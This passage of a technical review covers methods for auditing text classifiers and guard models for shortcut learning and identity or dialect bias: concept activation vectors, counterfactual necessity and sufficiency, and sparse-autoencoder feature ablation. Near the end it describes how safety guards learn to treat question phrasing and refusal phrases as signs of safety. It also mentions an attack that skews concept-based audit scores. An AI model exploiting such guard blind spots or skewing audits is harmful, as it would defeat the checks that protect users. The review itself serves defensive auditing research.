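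Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The method's scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most, picked the more important concept only 52% of the time.

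### Sentiment without a named group

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested an open classifier trained on CivilComments. The classifier gives separate scores for toxicity and for types of toxicity such as insults and identity attacks. Its developers had already trained it to make fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mention identities.

The concepts were five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. For each level, the researchers put each of 100 adjectives into the template "They are ...". They averaged the hidden states of 50 of these sentences, chosen at random, to get a vector, repeated this 100 times, and tested each vector on 1,000 random tweets.

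| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other labels scored at or near 0 throughout. As a check, the researchers added the template sentences to random tweets. Very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, negative ones by 0.12, and the rest by 0.01 at most.

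Averaging the concept examples departs from the original method, because it subtracts nothing for what all texts have in common. If m is the average hidden state of ordinary text and d is what the concept adds, then

S(x) = ∇z · m + ∇z · d

A control vector made from random tweets, for which d is close to 0, scored 0 on every label. The first term must therefore be negative or zero for nearly every test tweet, so a concept scores high only if its own contribution outweighs that term. This makes the high scores more convincing, but a score of 0 does not show that a concept has no effect.

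### Sentiment about a named group

The researchers then replaced "They" with seven identity groups, and with "These people" and "These things" as baselines.

| Subject | Toxicity, negative | Toxicity, neutral | Toxicity, very positive | Identity attack, neutral | Identity attack, very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
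| Trans people | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gay people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disabled people | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"These things" scored 0 at every level, so the template alone did not cause the high scores. Even very positive sentences about gay people, Black people or Muslims pushed most tweets towards "toxic", as did neutral sentences about trans people or immigrants.

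The toxicity column is better evidence of a shortcut than the identity-attack column. An identity attack has to name a group, so a classifier has some reason to raise that score when a group is mentioned, though little reason when the sentence praises the group. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier is not sensitive enough to negative statements about disabled people, but that row of their full table needs checking. It gives the same figures for toxicity as for obscenity, and the same figures for insults as for threats, which looks like a copying error.

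A t-test compared each set of 100 scores with the scores of random concepts. The scores for the concept of gay people hardly vary, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less for toxicity. But any two vectors share about half their sentences, and all the sentences follow one template. Although the test shows that the choice of adjectives did not produce the result, other sentences about gay people might not have the same effect.

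### Why error rates can miss this

Nejadgholi and colleagues call a classifier procedurally unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. For example, the toxicity score depends on what a sentence expresses about "These people", but praise and abuse of "Gay people" move the score in the same direction.

An error rate can stay the same despite this difference. A harmless tweet whose toxicity score rises from 0.05 to 0.30 is still classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but the same effect could lead the classifier to block a tweet that also contains a mild swear word. However, the count gives equal weight to a rise from 0.05 to 0.06, and the study reports changes in probability only for the sentences without a named group. The study therefore shows that the classifier processes these groups differently, but not how many posts it would wrongly flag as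 a result.

The sexual-content label scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for gay people at every level of sentiment, and 0 for the other groups. The cause may be that the word "gay" activates a feature for sexual content. But the averaged vector contains everything the sentences share, so it cannot separate this effect from a direct effect of the identity.

The study also had no sentences about straight, white or male people. That comparison matters because Proebsting and colleagues found that several moderation services over-flag "straight" as well as "gay". An auditor could make it with a test Kim and colleagues describe, which trains the separator on two concepts instead of one concept and random examples. Training it on sentences that apply the same adjectives to gay and straight people would give a vector for the difference between the groups.

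### Needed, or enough, for a hate label

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, asked a more concrete question about individual words. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless. For a text that the classifier labels hateful,

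necessity = Pr(label changes | the word is replaced)

sufficiency = Pr(label stays "hateful" | the word is kept and other words are replaced)

These are simplified versions of the study's definitions, close to how the researchers estimated them. A language model filled the gaps with phrases of one to seven words. The researchers trained it only on harmless text, so that a hateful label after the replacement would come from the words they had kept. They made about 100 changed versions for each word and gave more weight to those that isolated its effect.

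They applied this to six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either "hate" or "abuse" labels. The test sentences, taken from *HateCheck*, were explicit attacks on women or Muslims. The table compares sufficiency with how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group.

| Training data and label | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
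|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across the twelve pairs, the correlation between sufficiency and false positives is 0.95, although two pairs with similar sufficiencies, 0.71 and 0.74, have false positive rates of 36% and 78%. Still, testing on hateful sentences alone was enough to predict which classifiers would flag harmless ones.

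Low necessity predicts a different mistake, which is flagging sentences that insult objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The Founta "abuse" classifier had the lowest necessity values, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and flagged 37% of these sentences. The Vidgen "hate" classifier had values above 0.95 and flagged none.

Shapley values obscure this distinction because they give each word only one importance score. "Muslims" scored 0.39 in the Founta "abuse" classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson classifier, but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

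Estimating necessity and sufficiency requires only the guard's verdicts, so an auditor can do it even when a company offers the guard only as an online service. The method also measures changes in verdict, which affect users directly. But it works word by word, so it cannot easily test sentiment or dialect, and its results depend on how natural the replacements are. Concept activation vectors can test these broader properties, but they require access to the guard's hidden states and are less directly linked to its verdicts.

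Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, brought the two ideas together. They asked whether three classifiers treat negative emotion about a protected group as sufficient for abuse, which would make them flag "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." To capture the size of the effect as well as its direction, they added a second score:

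magnitude = (sum of all positive S(x)) / (number of texts)

The classifiers trained on the Jigsaw and TweetEval datasets both had a direction score of 1, the maximum. Their magnitudes were 0.04 and 0.15 respectively, and only the TweetEval classifier's differed significantly from that of random concepts. The TweetEval classifier was also the worst of the three at separating hateful sentences from sentences that condemn hate. The researchers advise using these scores only to compare classifiers, and three classifiers is a small sample for validating a measure.

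### How far the result depends on the examples

The 2023 study learned its vectors with a separator, which may have changed its results. Its third classifier was trained on CivilComments data, like the one in the 2022 study. When the template "They are ..." was filled with words of disgust, this classifier had a direction score of 0.48, which did not differ significantly from random. In the 2022 study, very negative adjectives in the same template scored 0.87 for toxicity. The word lists differ, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the identity results would be more secure if someone reproduced them with separator vectors.

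The score also varies by chance, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an auditor may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on several kinds of model, including text classifiers. The variance of the score often stops shrinking as N grows, because for texts with S(x) near 0, S(x) keeps changing sign between runs. They recommend using one large sample to get a stable vector, but many smaller runs to get a stable score.

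Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to split the sample in *α-TCAV*. They compute a single vector from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual score, the average of Φ(α × S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, the two tilted vectors for guard A score 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. Under a simplified statistical model, they show that a suitable α gives the same expected score as averaging many runs, with no more variance.

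Neither remedy helps if the examples are skewed, like the threats in African American English that made guard A appear to depend on dialect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this error with artificial pictures. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles on data in which only triangles could be red. "Red" received a high score, although the network probably did not use colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. They recommend checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and testing several layers, since neighbouring layers sometimes gave opposite results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class, which for dialect could mean using only harmless texts.

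An auditor could manipulate the results through the choice of comparison texts. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, call this choice "rather arbitrary", and they built an attack that shifts a vector to push its scores towards 0 or 1. A company that audits its own closed guard should therefore publish its comparison texts.

### Small steps and named concepts

S(x) describes an infinitely small step, so it cannot show whether adding or removing the whole concept would change a verdict. Some later methods add up the gradient over a longer path. Others, Wenkmann and Garreau report, represent a concept as a region instead of a single direction. Ablation is a more direct check because it produces a new verdict.

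*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) sets a stricter standard for automatic scores in language tests. Under this standard, a concept that should not affect the score suggests possible bias only if a linear classifier can recover it from the hidden states and the concept's direction aligns with the direction that raises the score. An auditor could apply the same rule to Shieldstral's logit gap, but would still need carefully chosen examples, because a vector that mixes two concepts can meet both conditions.

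The most basic limit is that the auditor has to name the concept first. An auditor who didn't choose to test gay people as a group would have missed the sexual-content result for them. One response is to build the concepts into the classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier whose concepts have adjustable gates, trained to reduce false positives about identities. It warns, however, that such a design "is not automatically less biased". Another response is to extract features first and label them afterwards. *Interpreto* (2025), an open-source library, supports this for text classifiers.

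## Sparse autoencoders: extracting concepts and removing a shortcut

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People name the features after the network has extracted them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of activations f, with one number per feature. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

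f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the hidden states, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to 0. Training needs only a large supply of unlabelled hidden states.

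The dictionary usually has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many. Researchers use such large dictionaries because they suspect that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, using the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A simple encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction and applies ReLU.

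| Concepts in the text | Hidden state | Before ReLU (A, B, C) | After ReLU (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The encoder recovers a single concept exactly. When two concepts occur together, it identifies both but at half strength, so the arrangement works best when each text contains few concepts.

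The penalty on activity also makes features look weaker than they are. If a concept has a true strength of 2, the activation that minimises (2 − f)² + λf is 2 − λ/2, which is 1.9 for λ = 0.2. TopK, a common alternative, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, readjusted the strengths of active features in trained autoencoders to best fit the hidden states. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the autoencoder with a penalty and hardly changed in the TopK one. TopK is therefore the better choice for an auditor who ranks features by strength.

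A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly. Those that Marks and colleagues trained missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the hidden states. A shortcut could lie in the missing part, where no feature would reveal it.

To ablate feature i without disturbing the missing part, an auditor subtracts only that feature's contribution, where v_i is its direction:

h′ = h − f_i × v_i

If the feature is inactive, f_i is 0 and the hidden state stays the same. But the ablation formula for guard B removed every hidden state's component along the dialect direction, even when the text had nothing to do with dialect. This difference is the main reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to do less damage than LEACE did when it erased directions from BERT.

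### Describing a feature from the texts that activate it

At first, a feature is identified only by a number. To describe it, researchers collect texts that activate it, highlight the words where it is active, and ask a language model what they have in common. To check the description, Karvonen and colleagues give it to a language model along with 14 new texts, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and ask which ones will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" would score 10/14 = 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only 0.09 above that baseline.

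Even an accurate description of a feature is weak evidence about the model. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, and the descriptions of those features scored only slightly lower than descriptions from the trained model. Like a probe, a description can show that a guard encodes a property, but not that the guard's verdicts depend on it.

A feature's description can also be too broad. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, so a narrow feature sometimes activates in place of a broader one, which researchers call absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. A feature that an auditor has labelled "African American English" could likewise be inactive on some texts in the dialect, and an audit that relied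 on it alone would miss them.

### Extracting concepts from a fine-tuned classifier

Most sparse autoencoders are trained on general text, and many of their features have nothing to do with moderation. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which is trained instead on a classifier's hidden states for the texts the classifier learned its task from. The method needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 texts. It takes one hidden state per text, from the position just before the model gives its answer. For models like BERT, it uses the hidden state of a special marker, which sums up the whole text.

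ClassifSAE adds two terms to the training loss of a TopK autoencoder:

loss = 0.01 × reconstruction + 1 × classification + 0.01 × activity rate

The classification term comes from a second, very simple classifier trained jointly with the autoencoder. It is trained to predict the original model's verdicts, rather than the correct labels, from only a small subset of the features. The subset therefore has to account for the model's mistakes as well, which auditors need because shortcuts show up in those mistakes.

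The activity-rate term stops features from activating on nearly every text. In a batch of 500 texts, it penalises all but each feature's 50 strongest activations.

Le Bail and colleagues kept 20 features for each classifier. To measure completeness, they replaced the hidden state with a version rebuilt from these features and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. To measure causal effect, they set one feature to 0 and counted how often the verdict changed.

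The second count depends heavily on which texts it includes. If a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, and ablating it changes the verdict on 40 of them, the average effect is 0.4% over all texts, which looks negligible, but 40% over the texts where the feature is active. An auditor looking for bias against a small group needs the 40% figure, because the average over all texts shrinks with the size of the group. The 0.4% figure is the one an operator needs to estimate the total number of affected messages.

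The experiments covered seven models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: classifying news by topic, film reviews by sentiment, tweets by sentiment, and tweets by whether they are offensive. The table gives the range across models after averaging over the tasks. HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP are earlier ways of extracting concepts without naming them first.

| Method | Verdicts unchanged with rebuilt hidden state | Verdicts changed by ablating one feature, where active | Texts on which a feature is active |
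|---|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% | 8–10% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.0% | 18–45% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% | 39–62% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% | 23–38% |

HI-Concept had the largest causal effect on six of the seven models, as expected, since its training directly rewards causal effect. But its features are active on about half of all texts, which makes them hard to link to a single cue. ClassifSAE's features had less causal effect but were active on fewer texts.

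On offensive tweets, the task closest to moderation, ablating a ClassifSAE feature changed 5% to 12% of the verdicts where that feature was active. This was more than with HI-Concept on five of the seven models. Because a single feature rarely decided a verdict, an auditor who ablates features one at a time could miss a shortcut spread over several.

These ablations used a hidden state rebuilt from only the 20 features, so they measure influence in a simplified copy of the classifier. The copy agreed with the original on at least 93% of offensive tweets, but an auditor should confirm any important finding on the original hidden states.

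Le Bail and colleagues measure a feature's coherence by how similar in meaning the texts that activate it are. This works well for news topics, where ClassifSAE scored 0.14 to 0.16 and an older method, whose features are active on every text, scored 0.06 to 0.07. On offensive tweets, ClassifSAE scored only slightly higher than the older method, at 0.22 to 0.25 against 0.20 to 0.21. The measure suits topics better than shortcuts, because a dialect feature would respond to texts on every subject and could score badly even if it captured the dialect perfectly.

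Their most useful result for auditing is a single example, in which the classifier put a news report on Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball under "World" instead of "Sport". Of the three active features, two were associated with sport. The third was associated with world events and responded strongly to "(AFP)", the abbreviation of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues think that the classifier had learned to associate "(AFP)" with world news because the agency's name often appears there. The feature turned up without anyone having to suspect news agencies beforehand. An auditor could test Le Bail and colleagues' explanation by deleting "(AFP)" and running the classifier again.

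The method also trained faster than HI-Concept on the news task, taking 14 minutes on one graphics card for the largest model, compared with 84 minutes for HI-Concept.

### Safety features in reward models and a toxicity detector

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on about 102,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then looked for safety features in them using an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They scored each feature as (p − r) / (p + r + C), where p is its total activity on preferred answers, r is its total activity on rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the highest-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues kept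 32 features with a rating of 5 and discarded the others as unrelated patterns. An auditor would want to read the discarded features first, because a feature that separates preferred from rejected answers without being relevant to safety is a candidate shortcut.

The description of the top-ranked feature can also mislead. GPT-4o described the feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its score of +0.59 means that it was more active on the preferred answers. Perhaps those answers were refusals that named the harm. Shi and colleagues then flipped the labels of the training pairs that scored highest on the 32 features. New reward models trained on the altered data were much worse at judging safety but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat. The features evidently identify influential training examples, but only an ablation would test whether the reward model itself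 relies on them.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released autoencoders for every layer of seven language models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. One application is a multilingual toxicity detector, which selects features associated with toxic text and classifies new text by applying a rule to their activity. A developer can read the description of every feature the detector uses, which is impossible with an ordinary guard. The selection can still pick up shortcuts. For example, skewed labels could add dialect features to the detector, and these would remain unless someone read the list and removed them.

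### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to remove a shortcut, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The set-up had no balanced training data, which last-layer retraining needs.

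SHIFT has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were 0, and list the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.

Running the model once per feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it:

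effect of ablation ≈ −f_i × (∂output / ∂f_i)

Concept activation vectors use only the rate of change. Multiplying that rate by the feature's activation also accounts for how strongly the feature is present in the text, so an inactive feature gets an estimate of 0. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the rate over ten points between 0 and the feature's actual activation.

They tested the resulting classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50% is ideal.

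| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating neurons instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns give the accuracy on each kind of biography. The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to roughly 92% and 84%. Retraining the classifier after the ablation brought its overall accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

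Marks and colleagues also tried choosing the features automatically, by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Profession accuracy was the same as with the person's choices, 88.5%. So a person who read the features did as well overall as a procedure that had the labels. (The reported worst-group accuracy for the automatic choice, 62.9%, can't be right for equal groups, because one of the other groups would need an accuracy above 100%.)

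Gender is an easy cue to judge because it is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, and words such as "she" make its features easy to recognise. In a guard, the person would have to judge features for insults, reclaimed slurs or sexual vocabulary, and the right choice would depend on the policy. SHIFT identifies features for review, but two careful people could ablate different ones.

### Scoring removal automatically

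Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders. They train a classifier on biased data, ablate the features that matter most to a probe for the unwanted property, and measure accuracy on balanced data. The spurious-correlation-removal score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

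The best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended property. If accuracy is 0.62 before the ablation and 0.80 after it, and the best accuracy is 0.90, the score is 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64. The score is 0 if the ablation leaves accuracy unchanged and negative if it lowers accuracy. The accuracies for SHIFT with a human judge give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

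The automated version needs labels for the unwanted property, in this case gender. It therefore tests how cleanly an autoencoder isolates a known concept, not whether a person could have found that concept unprompted.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders, usually ablating 20 features at a time. For most designs, larger dictionaries did worse. A larger dictionary tends to split a concept into narrower features, so ablating 20 features removes less of it. Dialect could likewise split into separate features for "finna", habitual "be" and double negatives. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved as the dictionary grew.

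Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated 20 gender features in Pythia-70M, the model Marks and colleagues used, and got very low scores, between 0.003 and 0.066, on four pairs of professions. In the example above, even 0.066 would raise accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.64. The difference from 0.86 probably has several causes. Gadgil and colleagues ablated features in a single layer, whereas Marks and colleagues had autoencoders for several components of every layer and did not limit themselves to 20 features.

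Gadgil and colleagues also found that pooling eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights did worse than training one large autoencoder. Pooling autoencoders that each learned what the earlier ones had missed gave the best scores. The researchers suggest that the first pool contained many near-copies of each gender feature, so ablating 20 features left too many copies in place. Such copies are one reason why a failed removal is weak evidence that a classifier ignores a cue.

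*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT worked better with an autoencoder specialised in the subject of the texts, which captured relevant features that a general one missed. This supports training the autoencoder on the classifier's own texts, as ClassifSAE does.

### What removal costs

Removing gender information from a profession classifier does little harm to its performance, because identifying a profession doesn't require knowing the person's gender. A guard such as Shieldstral, however, has to recognise the group named in a query, so an ablation that removed information about religion would prevent it from answering queries about attacks on Muslims.

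Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether a model can lose a stereotype while keeping its ability to recognise demographic groups. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a language model, to assign a gender or race to names, where the answer is often reasonable, and to professions, where it reflects a stereotype. They also asked it what education each profession requires. They then ablated 100 features in each layer, chosen either by their effect on the output or by how closely their activity correlated with a demographic group.

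| Features ablated | Change in bias about professions | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, chosen by effect | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race of names, chosen by effect | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race of professions, chosen by correlation | Slight reduction | −14.5% |
| Education, chosen by effect | +75.5% in education bias | Not applicable |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% in education bias | Not applicable |

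The first two rows are encouraging, but the gender result is small. Shan and Mueller measure bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution, which for gender is an even split:

KL = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. If a model describes people in a profession as men 90% of the time, the distance from an even split is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2) = 0.37. Reducing this distance by 6.1% would move the split from 90–10 to about 89–11. The results for most professions did not change.

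The larger reduction for race was uneven. Bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. A developer who checked only the average would have missed the increases.

The education result is the clearest warning that removing features can also remove information the model needs. Without the features chosen by effect, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" almost every time, whatever the profession, because it defaulted to the most common answer. A guard that lost necessary information might similarly label everything "safe", which would eliminate bias in its false positives but make it useless.

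Shan and Mueller also found that many of the features chosen by effect responded to formal writing and technical vocabulary, not to mentions of race or gender. The model may use such language as a stand-in for a group, as they suggest, but this also means the ablation removed features with other uses, and recognising names is a narrow test of the damage. After removing a dialect feature, a developer should measure misses and false positives for each policy category and each dialect, including those that had no problem before.

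### Features that match a concept but never respond to it

Bal raises the main technical doubt about these methods, which is that a feature's direction can match a concept's almost perfectly even if the feature never becomes active when the concept is present. This can happen because the direction belongs to the decoder, while the encoder determines when the feature is active. Bal calls such a feature causally inert, since ablating an activation that is already 0 changes nothing. This matters because researchers often conclude from a close match in direction that an autoencoder has found a concept.

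Bal built a tiny model that compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions, so that the true directions would be known. The model represented 22 of the concepts well. For each of the 22, Bal found the closest feature in each of two autoencoders, one well trained and one deliberately poor, and presented the concept alone 500 times. The usual standard for a match is a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means that the two directions are identical.

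The paper's abstract overstates how many of the features that pass this standard are inert, putting the share at up to 77% for the poor autoencoder. That figure comes from the first run, in which 17 of the 22 closest features never became active, but only one of those 17 had a similarity above 0.90. The other 16 were bad matches that no careful researcher would have reported. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter controls, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inert in the poor autoencoder, and 2 of 22 in the good one.

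All five cases have the same cause. The model had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned a single feature for that line. ReLU lets the feature activate on only one side. Because the matching standard ignored the sign, the feature counted as a match for both concepts. In one case, it was active every time the first concept was present and never for the second, although its similarity to the second was 0.9997. An auditor who tracks the sign would avoid this error.

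The same feature was still useful for changing the output. When Bal pushed the hidden state along the line in the opposite direction, the second concept's output rose 310 times as much as the average of the others. So the feature cannot detect the second concept but can produce it. Bal therefore recommends separate tests for reading a feature and for acting on it, both based on a ratio called specificity:

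specificity = (change in the target output) / (average size of the change in other outputs)

Applied to a suspected dialect feature in a guard, the tests would look like this:

| Test | What the auditor does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Compares the feature's direction with one learned from matched pairs | The two directions agree |
| Activity | Counts how many texts in African American English activate the feature | The feature responds to the dialect |
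| Ablation | Sets the feature to 0 on those texts and measures the change in score | The guard's verdicts depend on the feature |
| Steering | Adds the feature to the mainstream American English versions | Pushing the feature can change verdicts |

An auditor needs the ablation test to support a claim that the guard is biased. Steering alone could mislead, because steering along a feature's direction may change the score even if ordinary texts never activate that feature. The activity test takes almost no effort and would have identified all five inert features, so it makes sense to run it first. A feature can pass this test and still be too general, for example if it responds to all informal writing, so the auditor should also count its activations on informal texts in mainstream American English.

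Bal's test on a real model is too small to estimate how common the problem is. It compared 83 concepts with a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an old language model. Even with the standard for a match lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had one, and one of the seven features was inert. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from almost 0% to nearly 60%. More worryingly, one feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. An auditor who named features after their closest concept could have called it any of these.

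The doubt affects some methods more than others. SHIFT chooses features by their estimated effect on the output, and ClassifSAE measures what happens when features are ablated, so neither depends on matching directions. *SAFER* and *Qwen-Scope*'s toxicity detector find features by comparing their activity between texts. Those features must therefore respond to some difference between the texts, but a verdict may not depend on them.

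Bal also advises repeating the tests whenever a developer retrains the autoencoder, because a feature's effect is specific to one trained version. Gadgil and colleagues trained large autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B several times with the same settings and compared each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. The average similarity was only 0.27, so a dialect feature that an auditor tested in one version may have no close equivalent in the next.

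## Question words and refusal phrases as shortcuts in guard models

People judging real posts produced most of the skewed labels behind dialect and identity bias. But language models write much of the training data for guards, and developers' instructions to those models can create new shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards associate question words with safe prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards treat refusal phrases as evidence that a response is harmless. The team reduced this effect by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components.

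### How the training data became lopsided

Both studies examined WildGuardMix, a public dataset of 92,000 labelled examples. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it to train a guard model of the same name. To get harmful prompts, they asked GPT-4 for "requests that should be refused by a language model". For harmless prompts, they asked for requests that only sound dangerous, and gave the example of a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. All eight harmless prompts that they print as typical are questions. Tasawong and colleagues observed that the harmful prompts tend to be commands to write or create something.

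Rao and colleagues included the tennis question and others like it so that a guard would not treat "smash" as dangerous in itself. These examples protect against that shortcut but introduce another, because a guard can tell many of the safe prompts from the harmful ones by their grammar.

Rao and colleagues used a similar process for the responses, telling several language models to refuse or comply with each prompt. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and the researchers recategorised responses that did not match the instruction. This produces clear refusals and clear compliance, but few responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content.

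### Linking words to labels

To find the words that best predict a label, Tasawong and colleagues used a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is the share of all words in the dataset that are the word w in a text labeled y. The ratio compares how often w appears under that label with how often words in general do.

Suppose a dataset has a million words, half of them in safe prompts. A question word occurs 8,000 times, 7,200 of them in safe prompts. Its score for "safe" is 0.0072 × log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.0042. A rare word that occurs ten times, always in safe prompts, scores 0.00001 × log(1 / 0.5) = 0.000007. The rare word predicts the label perfectly, but the question word scores about 600 times higher because it occurs far more often, so a classifier can use it more.

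In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had used the same measure on a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The phrase most strongly linked to false claims was "did not". A classifier given only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the most common answer.

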